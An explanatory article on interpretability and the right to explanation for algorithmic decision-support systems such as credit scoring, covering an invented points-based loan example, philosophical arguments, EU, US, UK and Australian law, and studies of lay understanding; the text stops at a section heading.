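# Interpretability requirements for decision-support systems used by lay people

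## Decision-support systems and the lay people they affect

A decision-support system is software that produces a score, ranking or recommendation used in a decision about a person, whether or not a human makes the final decision. Lenders use such systems to estimate the risk of a loan, employers to sort applications, public agencies to pick addresses for inspection or job-seekers for support, and online platforms to remove content or close accounts. Developers build many of these systems with machine learning, in which an algorithm derives the rule from past cases. Most of the people affected by the decisions are lay people, meaning they have no training in machine learning or statistics. So are many of the loan officers and caseworkers who work with the output. Interpretability requirements specify what these people must be able to understand. Some come from law, and others from research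 on what a person needs in order to act on a decision or dispute it.

### From past cases to a score

A lender that wants to predict repayment starts with records of earlier borrowers. Each record holds facts about the borrower, called features, and the outcome the lender wants to predict, called the target, such as whether the borrower repaid on time. In training, a learning algorithm searches for the weights on the features that best fit the recorded outcomes. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (Zednik 2019) gives lending as a typical and fairly simple application. The algorithm correlates earlier applicants' income, age and home address with their later repayment, and the finished model uses a new applicant's data to estimate risk. Developers choose the type of model and the learning algorithm but usually not the individual weights, so even they may be unable to say how a large model arrives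 at its output.

A decision-support system usually outputs a score, a number that ranks people or estimates a probability. To turn the score into a decision, somebody must choose a threshold, the value at which a "no" becomes a "yes". In lending, the threshold depends on how much risk the lender is willing to take, so past repayments cannot determine it.

Austria's public employment service came close to using a system of this kind. *Information That Matters* (Schmude, Koesten and colleagues, 2024) describes the AMS algorithm, which a private company developed between 2015 and 2021 to predict job-seekers' chances of finding work. The algorithm used logistic regression, a standard statistical method, to convert a weighted sum of features, including age, education and nationality, into a probability. Each job-seeker would have received a short-term and a long-term score, which a counsellor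 would have used to choose support measures. The system never went live, and privacy objections put it on hold in 2021.

An invented example, far simpler than a real credit model, has the same parts and is small enough for anyone to check. A lender gives 2 points for every 100 euros of monthly income and 10 points for every year in the current job, and subtracts 40 points for every missed payment on record. Approval requires at least 60 points. The applicant earns 2,400 euros a month, has been in her job for 2 years and has one missed payment on record.

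| Feature | Her value | Rule | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | 2,400 euros | 2 per 100 euros | 48 |
| Years in current job | 2 | 10 per year | 20 |
| Recorded missed payments | 1 | minus 40 each | −40 |
| Score | | approval needs 60 | 28 |

An applicant falls 32 points short of the lender's cutoff, and the lender refuses her. The system's input is a recorded entry in a file, which may not match what she did.

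### Recommending, deciding and the steps in between

A system makes a recommendation when a person receives its output and then decides, and it makes the decision itself when an outcome such as a refusal follows automatically from its score. In practice, the distinction is less clear. Austrian counsellors could have changed the group to which the AMS algorithm assigned a job-seeker, but they would have had to give a reason, so disagreeing with the algorithm would have taken more work than agreeing.

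*Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) describes a loan scenario in which senior employees of the lender make the decision by setting the logic that turns an output into a yes or a no. The employee who meets the applicant only communicates the result, and may have no reasons to give if the applicant asks for them. For a system that suggests medical treatments, Tomsett and colleagues report some discussion among themselves over whether the doctor or the patient decides.

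It helps to break a decision into steps, here with the invented lender filled in:

1. Data: the lender gathers records of earlier borrowers. It knows how a loan turned out only where it made one, so the people it refused have no outcome on file.
2. Choice of target: somebody defines what the model should predict, perhaps one late payment, perhaps a loan that the borrower never repays.
3. Model: developers choose the features and the type of model, and training sets the weights (2, 10 and minus 40).
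4. Threshold: a manager sets the bar at 60.
5. Recommendation: the software computes 28 for this applicant and puts out "refuse".
6. Case decision: a loan officer confirms or overrides the recommendation, or the refusal goes out without anyone looking at it.
7. Notice: the lender tells the applicant about the refusal, with or without reasons.
8. Appeal: she asks for a review, and somebody upholds or reverses the decision.

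Everything up to the threshold happens before she applies and affects all applicants. A badly chosen target, for example, distorts every score the lender computes, whereas a false entry in her own file harms only her, at the recommendation stage. An explanation can cover this whole sequence. *On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making (2023)* based each of its explanations on a flow chart of the complete process, including the person who oversees the algorithm.

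### The lay parties and what they ask

The decision subject is the person the decision is about, here the loan applicant. Zednik distinguishes this person from the data subjects, the earlier applicants whose records were used to train the system and who may not know it.

Her obvious question is why the lender refused her. *Beyond Explanation* (2026), which also opens with a refused loan applicant, argues that research on algorithmic accountability has treated "Why this decision?" and "Was it correct?" as one question. Someone who asks only why is treating the decision as final, even though it may be wrong. The points table fully explains the refusal but doesn't help her find out whether the missed payment ever happened.

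Schmude and colleagues let lay people ask their own questions about an AI system. They recruited 24 people with little or no experience of AI, including job-seekers, personnel counsellors, retired people and care workers, and told each about either the AMS algorithm or a health wristband for older people. Participants then had 30 minutes to question the examiner before voting on whether to adopt the system. They asked whatever came to mind for the first half, and for the second they had a list of questions earlier researchers had collected from AI practitioners.

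Participants asked most often about technical specifications (187 questions), though many of these questions came only after they had seen the practitioners' list. Questions about which features counted, and why, mostly came up without the list, and almost all of them concerned the employment system. Another 89 questions were about use in practice, including who would operate the system, how it would fit into the existing organisation, and what options there were for correction. Eighteen were about what the institution intended by introducing the system. One job-seeker asked whether there was a right of appeal. Participants were voting on a system's adoption, not disputing a refusal of their own, so the counts are better evidence of the range of lay questions than of what a refused applicant would ask first. Schmude (2025), in *Explainability and Contestability for the Responsible Use of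 Public Sector AI*, nonetheless concludes from them that existing explanation methods do not address questions about a system's context and use at all.

*Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability* (2025) examines a situation closer to a real dispute. Yurrita, Verma and colleagues asked 21 people who had rented out their homes to imagine that a risk score had flagged them for illegal holiday letting. The city of Amsterdam had designed such a system but had not deployed it. Participants wanted information that would help them understand and correct the decision, and they wanted to discuss it with officials and with outsiders such as legal counsellors.

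The operator is the person who uses the output to decide, such as a loan officer or caseworker. Tomsett and colleagues call this person the executor, and use "operator" for whoever enters the data and reads off the result. An operator needs to know whether the output is right for the person at hand and what it leaves out. One counsellor in the study by Schmude and colleagues said that some job-seekers open up only in the second, third or fourth conversation, and would have needed to know that such conversations could continue alongside the algorithm. Operators also have to consider their own interests. In *Legally-Informed Explainable AI*, Mansi, Karusala and Riedl (2025) note that doctors may need to know how accepting or rejecting a system's output affects their liability.

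An explanation that helps the operator of a decision-support system may not help the person the decision affects. Mansi and colleagues argue that companies have an incentive to make explanations useful to decision makers but no incentive to make them useful to decision subjects. A lender also has a reason to limit what it explains, according to Tomsett and colleagues, because an applicant who understands the scoring well may be able to game it.

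Many people facing a decision have help from an adviser or advocate, such as a debt counsellor, case manager or lawyer, who is usually a lay person too. For *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt* (2024), Jin and Salehi interviewed 17 people in and around public defence in the United States about forensic software, such as facial recognition and programs that interpret mixed DNA samples. Defenders wanted to know how reliable the software was, which meant finding out how the developers had built and tested it and how police or laboratory staff had used it in the case at hand. They relied heavily on outside experts, whom they struggled to find and pay for. Defenders are also short of time. Jin and Salehi cite a 2019 report on New Orleans, where some defenders' caseloads had until recently left them seven minutes per client.

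Advisers do more than pass on information. In *Understanding Contestability on the Margins*, Karusala, Upadhyay and colleagues (2024) studied people seeking land and housing benefits near Chennai and affordable housing around Boston. In both places, people needed clear information about a decision to challenge it, but they also relied largely on the continuing work of NGO staff, case managers and lawyers. Neither setting used algorithms, so the finding is about appeals against public bodies in general, but there is little reason to expect a risk score to make advisers less necessary.

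*Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) notes that one person can hold several of these roles. A loan officer, for example, may apply for a mortgage at another bank. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) objects that sorting people by role tends to confuse what they know with what they need. An auditor may want the same detail about individual cases as a developer but lack the developer's training.

### Interpretability and explanation

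Interpretability is the degree to which a given person can grasp how a system turns inputs into outputs, so it depends on the person as well as the system. Zednik adopts the philosopher Paul Humphreys's account of opacity, in which a system is opaque to someone at a certain time if that person does not then know all the elements that matter for explaining it. The same credit model can therefore be clear to its developer and opaque to the applicant. An explanation is what a person is told or shown about the system or one of its decisions, and even a correct explanation may not improve that person's grasp of the system. In *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025) complain about how much usage of these terms varies. They link interpretability to how a model reached a decision and explainability to why.

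An explanation can also present the same content in different forms. Stumpf's university lecture *Explainable AI* shows one loan output in three versions: the number 0.67341, a split of 67% accept to 33% reject, and a sentence saying that acceptance is a little more likely. The sentence is the easiest to read but also the least precise.

Explanations differ in scope too. A global explanation covers the whole system, and for the invented lender it is the three point rules and the threshold. A local explanation covers one decision: 48 plus 20 minus 40 makes 28, and 28 is below 60. Stumpf lists five questions, from work by Brian Lim and Anind Dey, that users put to such systems, and all five have answers here:

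- What did the system do? It computed 28 and recommended refusal.
- Why? The missed payment took 40 points off a total of 68.
- Why did it not recommend approval? She was 32 points short.
- What if she had one more year in her job? She would have 38 points and still face refusal.
- How can she get approval? She needs changes worth at least 32 points.

The answers are easy to give because the model is readable as it stands, and anyone who can add can check them. The Amsterdam design used a random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees, and nobody can follow that by hand. To explain such a model, developers apply a second method afterwards. One such method, LIME, varies the inputs around a single case and fits a simple model to the changes in output. Another, distillation, trains a simple model to imitate the complicated one across all cases. Either way, the person reads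 a description of an approximation, which can be wrong about the original model. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the system computed.

A readable model avoids that risk but leaves much unexplained. The points table doesn't show why a missed payment deducts 40 points or why the threshold is 60. Those numbers depend on the data, the choice of target and how much risk the lender will accept. Paterakis and colleagues find that most explanation methods deal only with the model's output, and they propose also explaining the data, the set-up of the analysis, the learning process and the model's quality. They design these explanations for domain experts, data analysts and data scientists, not for loan applicants.

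## Why people are owed an explanation and what the law requires

The lender in the example could refuse the applicant and tell her nothing else. Philosophers disagree about whether this would wrong her. Legislators have mostly decided that she should get some information, at least about a decision as important as a loan, but their laws differ in what the lender must tell her and when. Several of these laws apply only if no human was meaningfully involved in the decision.

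### The argument from informed self-advocacy

An influential argument for a right to explanation comes from Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*. She borrows an account of rights from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who treats a right as a limit on what individuals or institutions may do at their own discretion. Limits of this kind are a burden, so each needs a justification. It must protect a weighty and widespread interest that is under threat, it must do so better than the alternatives, and its cost must be tolerable, meaning that nobody could reasonably reject it. For explanations, the argument runs as follows:

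1. People have an interest in informed self-advocacy, the ability to represent their interests to decision-makers and to pursue those interests within a set of rules.
2. This interest is weighty in hierarchical institutions that people cannot avoid, because such institutions are not fair or legitimate without it.
3. Opaque decision-making threatens the interest.
4. Explanations protect it better than other information does.
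5. Decision-makers can provide these explanations at a tolerable cost.
6. People therefore have a right to explanation against decision-makers in such institutions.

Informed self-advocacy consists of three abilities. Representation means having a say in the rules, as when the loan applicant comments on a proposed lending regulation. Agency means planning one's conduct to meet the rules, as when she stays in a job because the lender rewards it. Accountability means getting mistakes and unfairness corrected, as when she disputes the missed payment. Agency depends on accountability, since it makes little sense to work towards a loan for years if an uncorrected error can ruin the application.

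Vredenburgh's argument for a duty to explain covers institutions that use coercive power and those that distribute goods people can't reasonably do without, which can include a private lender. She doesn't claim that every difference in power creates this duty. People near the top of these institutions write the rules and have discretion in applying them, while knowledge of the rules is scattered among many employees. She draws a comparison with punishment, which most people consider legitimate only if the person punished had a chance to obey the law. Josef K., in Kafka's *The Trial*, never learns the charge or the rules, so he can neither obey nor appeal.

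The threat in her third premise is older than machine learning, as Kafka's novel shows, but algorithms have given it a new form. In 2009 Washington, D.C. introduced IMPACT, a private company's model that scored teachers to help decide whom to fire. Teachers who lost their jobs could not find anyone to explain why.

The fourth premise needs more defence, because evidence of wrongdoing might seem to be enough without an explanation. Kyle Behm, who had a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, applied for a series of low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013, and every employer rejected him after a personality test. No employer explained why, but a friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. His father, a retired lawyer, used this information to file a discrimination complaint. Vredenburgh replies that most applicants don't have a father with legal training. Someone who learns that an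 employer rejected her over her credit score is unlikely to know that the employer used it to measure trustworthiness, or that it is a doubtful measure. She needs to know why the employer considers the score relevant.

Vredenburgh therefore asks for two kinds of rule-based explanation. A normative explanation gives the rule and the main reasons for it. The invented lender might tell the applicant that each recorded missed payment lowers the score by 40 points, because earlier borrowers with such records repaid less often. A causal explanation describes what people in general can do to bring about the result that the rule rewards, such as what helps borrowers repay. It doesn't trace how the software handled one file. Vredenburgh thinks causal explanations also reduce gaming, because they encourage people to become better borrowers instead of improving whatever the lender measures.

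The most difficult part of the argument is the burden of providing explanations. An explanation must be true and intelligible to be useful. A simple one may leave out what matters, while a detailed one may help only experts and people who can afford to hire them. Tailoring each explanation to its reader would avoid this problem, but decision-makers would have to collect extensive data about each person and document every small step. Vredenburgh proposes requiring only a high-level description of the rules and giving people free access to experts and advocates. A lender could keep a complex model and explain it with simpler rules that approximate it. A free adviser would help applicants use those rules, and would see enough cases to notice patterns that no single applicant could.

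She supports this with the example of an Australian system that sent out welfare debt notices. It spread each person's yearly income evenly over the year's fortnights, so it overstated what people with seasonal or irregular work had earned in lean periods. After public campaigns revealed the method, people could correct mistaken debts without knowing how the software had treated their own case. However, the error in this example was in the rule, and knowing the rule would not reveal an error in an applicant's own file.

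Vredenburgh accepts that some complex procedures allow only very abstract and slightly inaccurate explanations. If the stakes are high and the procedure distributes harms or entitlements, the right to explanation rules out opaque procedures whose rules people cannot learn how to meet. If it distributes benefits, a more abstract explanation may be enough, as long as competitors are equally well informed. She treats credit as an entitlement and considers one lender's decision weightier than one employer's. She also concedes that explaining a refusal achieves little without an appeals process.

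### Objections and replies

Human decisions are opaque too. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, review evidence of this and worry that critics hold algorithms to a standard that people don't meet. A loan officer may reject an applicant for looking untidy and sincerely believe the reason was income. Judges and officials give short practical reasons, and nobody expects them to disclose the mental processes behind those reasons. Zerilli and colleagues think explanations of algorithms should give practical reasons of this kind. They support some right to explanation, but they object to demands for access to a system's inner workings, especially if these demands lead institutions to choose a less accurate system.

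In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill replies that humans and machines are opaque in different ways. Human decision-making evolved slowly and works much the same way from person to person, whereas AI systems change fast and learn from very different data. A system could therefore discriminate in ways nobody has learned to look for. Part of Hill's argument concerns AI that might destroy humanity, which has little bearing on loans, and he doesn't show that actual lending models hide new kinds of discrimination. In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh also defend a higher standard for algorithms, but only in two kinds of situation.

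Vredenburgh's argument applies to any institution that people cannot avoid, whether or not it uses computers, so it doesn't need a double standard for humans and machines. She asks for a rule and the main reasons behind it, which is fairly close to the practical reasons that Zerilli and colleagues recommend.

The institutional objection is that there are better ways to get what explanations are supposed to provide. Taylor (2024), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, accepts that explanations would help people judge whether a decision was fair, pursue their own goals and check whether a system harms society more widely. To do this, an explanation has to suit the purposes of the person asking and identify difference makers, the factors that, if absent, would have changed the decision. Taylor argues that this information, particularly about reasons, is often difficult or impossible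 to extract from automated systems. If explanations are too burdensome to provide, there can be good reasons to provide them without people having a right to them. Taylor recommends evaluating automated systems by their outcomes, for example through audits.

Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) go further in *No right to an explanation*, arguing that the most plausible versions of the right are superfluous, impossible to satisfy or not the best way to secure what their defenders want. They also see no reason to demand more justification for automated decisions than for similar areas of science-based policy. They admit that sometimes only an explanation would reveal that a decision was unjustified, but they consider these cases too rare and scattered to justify a right.

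The loan example is one of the cases they admit. An audit could find that the points system predicts repayment well and treats different groups alike, yet miss a false entry in one applicant's file. How rare such errors are is an empirical question. Even if they are rare, applicants may still be owed an explanation, since courts of appeal also exist for the minority of judgments that are wrong.

Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, considers outcome-based and procedural arguments for requiring explanations. To satisfy them all, he would avoid systems that largely replace human decision-making and leave people to check outputs. He would still allow opaque systems to support high-risk decisions in other roles, provided that somebody can explain the decision. This is a partial concession to Taylor, because nobody has to extract an explanation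 from the model any longer, but it depends on a human actually making the decision.

Grote and Paulo argue in *A Minimalist Account of the Right To Explanation* (2025) that interpreting an algorithmic explanation correctly takes statistical literacy and knowledge of the field, and that lay people can't be expected to have either. They propose that independent institutions establish that models are safe, as in medicine. Vredenburgh's answer to this problem is to provide experts free of charge, but experts can be hard to get, as the public defenders in Jin and Salehi's study found.

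Another option is to give explanations that demand less of the reader. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, point out that understanding a statement such as "a higher income would have got you the loan" requires no statistics, and that children learn to reason this way about the past between the ages of five and twelve. Grote contributed to both the objection and this reply. But he and Huang doubt that a single statement of this kind usually gives people enough to challenge a decision, so they would add background documentation, caseworkers and a limited number of chances to query the model. They also see a drawback in the alternatives proposed by Taylor, by Karlan and Kugelberg, and by Grote and Paulo, which all leave out the individual's agency.

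### Justification, recourse and contestation

Some of this disagreement arises because people want explanations for different purposes. Huang and Grote separate three of them: justification, recourse and contestation.

Justification concerns whether the lender should use the model at all. The evidence includes the model's error rate on test data, how closely those data resemble the data of real applicants, and whether the outcome it predicts measures what the lender claims to care about. Ordinary applicants can't evaluate this evidence. Experts have to produce it, developers and lenders carry the burden of proof, and the public is entitled to assurance that someone competent has checked the model.

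Recourse is what a person can do to get a better decision next time. The applicant accepts the refusal as correct and asks what to change. For instance, an extra 1,600 euros of monthly income would add 32 points and bring her to exactly 60. She and the lender are cooperating, in that she trusts both the scoring rule and the advice.

Contestation concerns the decision the lender has already made. The applicant believes it is wrong, and without the recorded missed payment her score would be 68, enough for approval. The relationship is now adversarial. She has to detect the error, and the lender may prefer that she doesn't, because an error can damage trust in the lender or expose it to liability. Huang and Grote therefore require only information that shows a serious possibility of error, which is enough to trigger a review but not necessarily to overturn the decision.

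An explanation can serve one of these purposes and fail another. Telling the applicant to earn 1,600 euros more does not help her if she never missed a payment, and it may persuade her to accept a mistaken refusal. The difference is greater in cases of discrimination. PPC Land (2026) describes a Finnish man who asked why a lender had automatically rejected him and learned that he would have received the loan if he had been a woman or if his mother tongue had been Swedish. This explanation gave him strong grounds for a complaint but no useful advice on how to qualify.

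The institutional objection is strongest when the aim is to justify a system, because audits and independent testing are a good way to do that. It is much weaker against contestation, where one person needs information about one decision. Kolářová and Schmude (2025), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, object to leaving justification to experts alone. They think current explanations focus too much on how a system works, and they would give decision subjects justifications as well. In the loan case, that would mean telling the applicant why a missed payment should count against them as much as four years in a job count in their favour.

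### The dispute over the GDPR

Since before the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) began to apply in 2018, lawyers have argued about whether it contains a right to explanation. Article 22 restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, the law permits them or the person explicitly consents. When the basis is a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, state their point of view and contest the decision. Articles 13, 14 and 15 require organisations to give people "meaningful information about the logic involved". The word "explanation" is used about these decisions only in recital 71, which is part of the regulation's non-binding introductory text that guides interpretation.

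In *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued that the GDPR gave people no right to an explanation of an individual decision. They noted that legislators had put the explanation in the recital but left it out of the binding safeguards in Article 22. They read the other articles as giving people a right to information about how a system works in general, partly because the phrase "envisaged consequences" of processing suggests information given before a decision.

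Selbst and Powles replied in the same year, in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*, that information about a system's logic is meaningful only if it helps a person exercise her rights, such as contesting a refusal. They also questioned the division between explaining a system and explaining a decision. In the example of the invented lender, anyone who has the complete scoring rule and the applicant's data can work out why she scored 28.

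The Court of Justice of the EU held on 7 December 2023 (C-634/21) that computing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had supplied a score to a lender that then refused a woman a loan. When she asked how it had reached the score, SCHUFA gave her the number and a broad outline of the method. It withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets and maintained that its customers made the decisions. If only the lender's refusal had counted as a decision, SCHUFA could have refused her the information, and the lender might have been unable to provide it because it didn't know how the score was calculated.

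*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) concerned what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found that she wasn't creditworthy enough. On 27 February 2025 the Court held that Article 15 gives a person in her position a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. The explanation must be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets that standard. The Court suggested that telling her to what extent different data would have led to a different result could be enough.

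This shows that the critics of Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi were largely right. The right to an explanation exists, although it comes from Article 15 of the GDPR and covers only automated decisions as defined in Article 22. The person affected must also ask for the explanation.

The Court also rejected blanket exclusions for trade secrets, such as the Austrian rule that generally denied access to information that would endanger a business secret. A company that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. The company can't decide this itself, as SCHUFA had in effect done.

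Scholars still disagree about the value of the right to an explanation. Loredan (2026), in *The Legal Architecture of Explainability by Design*, calls the requirement fundamental but controversial. *An Uninterpretable Right*, which draws on the Dun & Bradstreet judgment, is more critical. It argues that the right gives people misleading reassurance, because legal explanations presuppose intelligible causes and a justification, and most modern machine-learning systems can supply neither. This criticism applies mainly to complex models. A company that can't explain its model could switch to one it can explain, and the judgment gives it a reason to switch.

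Article 22 may change, because the European Commission has proposed amending it in the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. According to PPC Land, the Dutch government warned in November 2025 that some of the package's amendments went beyond simplification and threatened core principles of data protection. Negotiators still disagreed about the rules on automated decisions in April 2026.

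### What the Dutch draft guidance would put in a notice

The Court set a standard of intelligibility but didn't write a model notice. In April 2026 the Dutch data protection authority published a 31-page draft that comes closer to one. The authority took comments until 26 May and planned to use them for the final version, so the details below come from the draft.

Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026) describes two kinds of explanation in the draft. Organisations should always offer a general explanation, usually before the decision, for example when a person fills in an application form. It covers the categories of personal data that the organisation may use and the overall weight of the factors. A specific explanation is available on request after a decision and has to include:

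- the personal data that served as factors in the decision;
- the essential elements of the algorithm, such as the weight of each factor in this case and any intermediate scores or categories;
- the relationship between the data and the outcome.

An organisation normally has one month to respond to a request. It can take up to two more months if the case is complex, but it must tell the person about the delay within the first month. The authority recommends presenting the material in layers, so that the person first sees the decision, its consequences, her rights and the most relevant data, and can then click through to the details of how the algorithm treated her case.

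The draft is strict about wording and cites an Amsterdam court that found "may", "could" and "possibly" too unclear for an explanation. PPC Land also reports an example of a poor notice, in which a lender tells a loan applicant that it rejected her because she scored high on "FEAT_1_V.0.1". In the improved version, the lender tells her that it rejected her application and that the amount she asked to borrow affected the decision most.

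The improved notice is much easier to read, but it omits how much she could have borrowed and which figure the lender had on file. It would work as a first layer, with those details in a second. A fuller notice can still be short if the model is simple. The invented lender could write: "We refused your loan. You scored 28 points, and approval requires 60. We deducted 40 points because our records show one missed payment. If this record is wrong, tell us and an employee will review the decision." The applicant can then check a specific record and object if it is wrong.

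Such a notice is harder to write for some models than for others. The authority places models on a spectrum from insightful to opaque. Its example of an insightful model predicts house prices in Groningen as 100,000 euros plus 5,000 for every square metre, so anyone can see how an extra square metre changes the price. Such models are linear and have few interacting factors, and their output always moves in the same direction when a given input increases. Explaining larger models requires additional techniques, such as calculating the weight of each factor or showing fictitious cases with a different outcome. According to an interdisciplinary study that the authority cites, none of the available techniques yet explains a decision completely enough for the individual to check it. The organisation may therefore have to add information.

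The Dutch authority sees no technique that currently explains the most opaque models sufficiently, and it does not accept a language model's account of its own decision as a substitute. Before deploying such a system for automated decisions, an organisation must work out whether it can meet its duty to explain them. Taylor treats the difficulty of extracting explanations as a reason to doubt the right to an explanation, whereas the authority sees it as grounds for doubting the system.

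Organisations may limit an explanation to protect a trade secret or to prevent people from gaming the system, but only if they can point to a concrete interest or risk. They must still explain as much as they can, and tell the person that the explanation is limited and why. They must also tell her that she can complain to the authority and go to court.

Few of these rights help people who don't know about them. That same month, the authority published a survey of 1,480 Dutch residents in which nearly two in five didn't know they could ask for human intervention in an automated decision. An explanation available only on request will reach few of these people unless the first notice tells them what they can ask for.

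### Duties under other laws

Article 22 of the GDPR applies only when the decision is solely automated. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions that a person, such as a loan officer, makes based on an AI system's output. It gives the person affected a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including credit scoring, recruitment and access to public benefits. It applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, and if other EU law does not already provide the same right.

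*The Right to Explanation* (2025), a law article with the same title as Vredenburgh's, finds the provision innovative but structurally weak, particularly on enforcement and accountability. The provision will also not take practical effect for some time. *The National Law Review* reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to two new dates, the earlier of which is 2 December 2027.

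American credit law is older and in some respects more direct. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, apply to both human and automated decisions. A lender generally has to notify an applicant of a refusal within 30 days of receiving a completed application. The notice must give the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can request them. Regulation B does not accept a statement that she failed to reach a qualifying score. When giving reasons, the lender would therefore need to write something like "missed payment on record" rather than "Your score was 28."

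The official commentary on Regulation B doesn't require the lender to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. If a lender scores the age of her car, it must disclose that factor even if she can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan. She learns which factor was used but gets no justification for it, so the notice falls short of what Vredenburgh wants. The notice does help her deal with errors in her file. If the lender relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires it to name the agency that supplied it and tell her she can get a free copy and dispute mistakes.

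California's privacy regulations require explanations for more than credit decisions, and businesses must comply by 1 January 2027. The rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in significant decisions, such as those about jobs, housing and lending. Businesses must give notice before they use the technology and, on request, explain its logic and how they used its output in the decision about that person. The rules don't cover much of the data that banks hold, because California's privacy act exempts information covered by federal financial privacy law.

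Colorado's rules are due to take effect on the same day, after the legislature postponed the start of an act it passed in 2024. They give people information about an adverse decision, an opportunity to correct wrong personal data, and a way to seek human review. This combination is more useful for contesting a decision than a list of reasons is.

In the United Kingdom, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the restrictions inherited from the GDPR. Organisations can now make significant decisions without meaningful human involvement in more circumstances, though tighter limits apply when they use sensitive data. When they do make such decisions, they must give people information about them and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

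Australian law requires much less. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Privacy Act must describe certain automated decisions in their privacy policies, including the kinds of personal information the programs use and the kinds of decisions they make or substantially assist. The duty is broad because it covers programs that only contribute to a human decision. But a privacy policy gives only a general explanation, and the duty does not entitle a refused loan applicant to learn why the lender refused her.

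| Law | Who can receive the information | What they receive | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 13 to 15 and 22 | People subject to a solely automated decision with significant effects, including a score on which a lender draws strongly | Meaningful information about the logic; on request, an intelligible account of the procedure and principles applied to their data | General information when the organisation collects data; an individual explanation on request, normally within a month; in force |
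| EU AI Act, Article 86 | People adversely affected by a decision based on the output of a listed high-risk system, even if a human decides | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | On request, after the decision; high-risk duties postponed to December 2027 at the earliest |
| US credit law | Applicants whom a lender refuses, with or without automation | The specific principal reasons, or notice of the right to request them | Generally within 30 days of a completed application; in force |
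| California privacy regulations | People subject to significant decisions in which technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgment | Prior notice; on request, the logic and how the business used the output | Before use and on request; duties due 1 January 2027 |
| Colorado | People who receive an adverse decision in areas such as lending, jobs and housing | Information about the decision, correction of data and a route to human review | After the decision; duties due 1 January 2027 |
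| UK, Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | People subject to significant decisions without meaningful human involvement | Information about the decision and the means to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it | In connection with the decision; in force since February 2026 |
| Australia, Privacy Act | Anyone who reads the organisation's privacy policy | Kinds of personal information used and kinds of decisions made or assisted by programs | In the published policy, from 10 December 2026 |

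## Whether lay people understand the explanation

The GDPR requires an explanation to be intelligible, and the AI Act requires it to be clear and meaningful. Whether an explanation meets these standards depends on who reads it. A developer who knows the scoring rule can't easily judge what a loan applicant will understand from a sentence about it, so researchers have tested explanations on lay people. Some quiz people on what a system does. Others ask whether people feel they understand the system, trust it or consider its decision fair, and people can say yes to all of this without knowing what the system does.

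### What counts as understanding

A person who understands a decision-support system can at least predict its output for a new case, say what would change an output, and notice when an output is wrong. Given the invented lender's point rules, the applicant should be able to work out that someone with an income of 3,000 euros a month, one year in a job and no missed payments scores 70 and gets the loan. She should see that two more years in her own job would raise her score to only 48. She should also notice if the lender wrongly told her that she had scored 18, or if it deducted points for a payment she had made on time.

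These abilities don't always go together. An applicant may add up the points correctly without thinking to check the record behind the deduction, or may know that the record is false but not know whether correcting it would get her the loan.

Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*, adapted a definition from Weld and Bansal, under which people understand an algorithm if they can see which attributes cause its action and predict how a change in the situation would alter it. Researchers have not agreed on a test of understanding. In the earlier experiments that Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024) review in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, some researchers asked people to name a model's most important feature, while others checked whether people could tell when an explanation was counterfactual. Lage and colleagues came closer to testing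 for errors by asking participants to verify outputs as well as derive them.

According to Kolářová and Schmude, people interpret algorithmic systems as if the systems had intentions, so to understand a system they also want to know its purpose and how the institution uses it. A loan applicant might calculate every score correctly and still believe that the lender is measuring her honesty, and a quiz about the scoring would not reveal this misunderstanding.

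Asking people whether they feel informed takes only one question, so it is easier than measuring whether they understand, but it is a poor substitute. People's preferences can also mislead. In *Better Together?*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues cite a study by Szymanski and colleagues in which lay users preferred visual explanations but performed better with written ones.

*Towards a Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim, 2017) proposes three ways of evaluating interpretability. In an application-grounded evaluation, real users carry out the real task. For example, refused applicants receive an actual notice and decide whether to dispute it. A human-grounded evaluation uses a simplified version of the task that lay people can do, such as answering questions about an imaginary applicant. A functionally-grounded evaluation has no participants,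 and researchers instead measure a property that they assume makes a model easier to understand, such as having few rules. The experiments below are human-grounded. They cost little to run and are well controlled, but the participants had no loan or job at stake and no records of their own to check.

### Quizzes about a system

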